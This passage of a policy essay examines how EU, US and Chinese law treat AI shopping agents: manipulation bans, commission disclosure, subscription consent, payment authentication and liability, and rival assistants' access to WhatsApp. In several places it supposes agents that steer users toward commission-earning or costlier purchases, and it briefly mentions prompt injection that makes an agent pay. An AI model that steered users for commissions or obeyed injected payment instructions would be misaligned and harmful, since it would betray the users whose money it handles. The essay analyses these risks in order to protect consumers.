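It is unsettled whether an agent built into WhatsApp counts as a separate service. Meta could argue that the agent is part of WhatsApp, so no data moves to another service. If that argument succeeded, the rule would be weakest for the most closely integrated agents. It is also unsettled whether Meta needs Maria's consent. On a literal reading it would, because she presumably uses WhatsApp too and the data about her illness is hers.

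### Choosing the present

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

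An agent that misled a user into an unaffordable loan could fall under these bans, but one that favoured a 45-euro present over an equally good 30-euro one probably wouldn't, because a 15-euro loss is small. The act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time. But a regulator would have to add up many purchases and show that the user would have chosen differently, and few outsiders have the records to do that. It is also unclear whether other EU rules would help. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission is still assessing whether AI agents fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, and two Italian authorities disagree about it.

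The Commission proposed more specific rules on 11 November 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 26 covers software that concludes contracts for consumers, as the law firm William Fry explains in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings, and could change it at any time:

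- The consumer confirms every contract.
- The consumer confirms only some contracts, for example those above a certain price.
- The agent concludes contracts without confirmation.

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Suppose the user lets the agent buy anything under 50 euros without asking, and the shop pays the platform a 10% commission on 45 euros' worth of creams. The agent would have to disclose the 4.50 euro commission and wait for the user's answer. An agent funded by subscriptions instead of commissions could buy the creams without asking.

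This rule addresses the incentive to steer users more directly than any rule now in force, but the warning itself may achieve little. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not reliably change how many people chose a sponsored book. The rule may work better by making commissions less attractive, since a platform that gave them up could offer a more convenient agent with fewer prompts. But if most shops paid commission, users would face a prompt at nearly every purchase and might stop reading them.

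Article 26 also excludes financial services. Other EU laws protect borrowers, but the exclusion is unfortunate, because bad advice about a loan can cost a user far more than bad advice about a gift.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban ten specific dark patterns and manipulative interface design in general. The general ban covers interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It is unclear how this applies to a page that deceives only the consumer's agent. Busch wrote in July, before the proposal, that EU law protected people from dark patterns but gave their agents no equivalent protection. A court could well decide that deceiving the agent deceives its user, but an explicit provision would be simpler.

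The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council of member states still have to take positions. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Digital Markets Act took almost two years from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace the Digital Fairness Act's rules would apply from late 2029. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), which came out the same day as the proposal, left open how well the act would protect people who use AI agents.

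Chinese and proposed EU rules on personalised prices do not clearly prevent an agent from showing more expensive gifts to a user with a large bank balance, as long as each gift costs everyone the same. China's Personal Information Protection Law forbids companies from using automated decisions to give people unreasonably different prices or other terms. The proposed EU rule protects only people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors or vulnerable.

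American law focuses on how the seller obtained consent. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds, to settle an FTC case over its Prime subscription service. The FTC had accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

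The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, on which the case relied, requires a seller to disclose the terms of a subscription and get the consumer's express informed consent before charging for it. These requirements are harder to apply when an agent does the shopping. Suppose the shop offers free delivery to anyone who starts a trial membership, and the user's agent accepts to stay under 50 euros. The agent may have processed all the terms, but the user knows nothing about the membership. A clear "decline" button doesn't help much if the agent has a reason to accept. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that businesses can't abdicate responsibility for their agents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). That principle is easiest to apply when the shop's own agent signs somebody up. When the customer's agent does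 it, the shop can reply that it dealt honestly with the agent.

### Paying for it

In the EU, an online payment normally needs strong customer authentication. The payer has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The authentication also has to be tied to the exact amount and payee, so an agent can't change either afterwards.

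This confirmation protects well against theft, but like a signed mandate, it can't show whether the agent chose well. The law was written for shoppers who had already decided to buy, but a user with an agent may not consider the purchase until asked to confirm it.

An agent could use two exceptions to strong authentication. Banks may skip it for online payments of up to 30 euros, until the payments since the last check reach a limit of either 100 euros in total or five payments. They may also skip it for shops the user has put on a list of trusted payees. Both exceptions suit routine shopping, but an agent that favours the wrong shop could buy from it several times before the user sees a prompt.

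The bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. After the theft of a card or phone, the customer bears at most 50 euros of the loss, unless they were grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. A payment for a present is authorised if the user confirmed it, even if the agent gave bad advice. For payments made through the merchant, the user can ask the bank for a refund within eight weeks if they didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. That might help someone whose agent shopped under a vague payment mandate, but not someone who set a limit of 50 euros and paid 45.

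Under the US federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer from a consumer's bank account is unauthorised only if someone without actual authority initiated it and the consumer got no benefit. Someone who lends a friend their card is usually liable for whatever the friend spends until they tell the bank that the friend may no longer use it. If courts treated the company behind an agent like that friend, a user who allowed the agent to spend $50 could be liable for the full amount if it spent $500. The act refers to a "person", and it is unsettled how it applies to software that exceeds its instructions. If an attacker used prompt injection to make the agent pay, the user would have a better claim, because they never gave the attacker access.

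An order placed by an AI agent is probably valid in the United States. The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because an "electronic agent" took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. State law largely determines whether it is.

Banks also lack the facts they would need to apply these rules. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed mandate would supply some of the missing information. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, some large banks prefer to avoid the problem by keeping agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers expect litigation.

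### China's planned standard for agents

China is reportedly preparing rules that would cover the missing records. TMTPost reports that a mandatory national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求), has passed project approval, and links it to requirements for logs of what an agent does, clear authorisation and traceability. The article cites trade media and is labelled as AI-generated. An entry in the register of the Standardization Administration of China, the government body responsible, would be much better evidence of the standard's stage.

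Project approval is an early step. Drafting, public consultation (normally at least 60 days), technical review and final approval come afterwards. Once a mandatory standard is in force, companies may not provide products or services that fail to meet it, so this one could bind Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. It would have more legal force than the voluntary industry guidelines on dual authorisation.

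The protection it gives users will depend on whether the logs record the agent's reasons as well as its actions. A log that quoted Maria's message as the reason for the creams would create another copy of her diagnosis. Companies could reduce that risk by storing a reference to the message instead of its text.

### Which assistants may work inside WhatsApp

If a user distrusts a platform's own agent, their access to a rival one is a matter for competition law in the EU. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 after Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp in a way that kept rival AI assistants off the app. Meta then offered access for a fee, which Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, considered too high for competitors to sustain, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026).

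On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that this was the first interim order of its kind since 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. It called the decision "regulatory overreach" and argued that it gave OpenAI and other large companies free use of a product that many European businesses pay for.

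The Commission has since published the full decision. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The order is temporary, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

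For now, the order only lets people chat with a rival assistant inside WhatsApp, much as they would with a business, and doesn't give the assistant their conversations with Maria. The user could still describe Maria's tastes and get an independent suggestion, which is a useful check on Meta's own agent and exposes less of Maria's data.

In the US, the appeals court's ruling for Perplexity in its dispute with Amazon didn't give outside agents a general right of access. Senator Mark Warner's AI Agent Act would make large platforms admit outside agents and require the platforms' own agents to be loyal to their users, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* adds that Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and duties like those of a fiduciary, someone who must put a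 client's interests first. The bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Do stricter rules just mean more prompts?

Advocates of stricter rules argue that users shouldn't have to defend themselves against practices that companies design, test and profit from. Domínguez de Olazábal makes this case in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), written for European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups. She cites the Commission's estimate that its proposals could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer harm a year. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few had become dominant, when intervention was difficult and costly, and Busch considers waiting riskier than acting early for agents too.

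Industry groups reply that Europe has enough rules. Peters (2026) makes this objection for CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. The example of the present for Maria supports the objection to some extent. Before the creams arrive, the user might have to agree to a search of the chats, the use of their own sensitive data, a transfer of data between services, a purchase that earns the platform a commission, and the payment. Maria might have to agree as well. The user may get the first three requests only once, but the other two could come with every purchase.

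Such requirements can also favour large companies. A platform's agent can collect many permissions from a user at once, while an outside agent may have to obtain them from several companies, any of which can refuse. A registry of trusted agents would help shops recognise honest ones, but a small developer may struggle to qualify. The rule on commissions could also favour large platforms, because they can finance their agents from other business, while a start-up may depend on commissions. The DMA does the opposite, because its limits on combining data bind only gatekeepers.

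Privacy arguments deserve some suspicion in these disputes, whoever makes them. *Apple says Meta is crossing the line* (Chan, 2024) recounts Apple's 2024 warning that Meta's requests for access to iPhone functions could let Meta read all of a user's messages. Meta's spokesman answered that Apple used baseless privacy claims to defend anticompetitive behaviour. Two years later, Meta was itself resisting access. As with the Doubao phone, both the privacy risk and the commercial motive can be real.

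Stricter rules don't have to mean more prompts. Domínguez de Olazábal warns against repeating what happened with cookie banners, where companies made a legal safeguard an obstacle for users. She is writing about off switches for addictive features, but the same could happen to an agent's confirmations. A ban on fake notifications requires no action from the user, and neither would a ban on ranking gifts by commission or a duty to keep a log. Busch suggests building duties into the technical protocols that agents use, so that an agent would receive the full price and the cancellation terms automatically. He also wants lighter rules for agents that ask at every step than for those that act alone.

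The case for bans is strongest where consent is least effective. A user can't judge how shops they never saw were ranked, and can't consent on Maria's behalf. A prompt about the price is still worth keeping, because the user can judge whether 45 euros is too much for a present.
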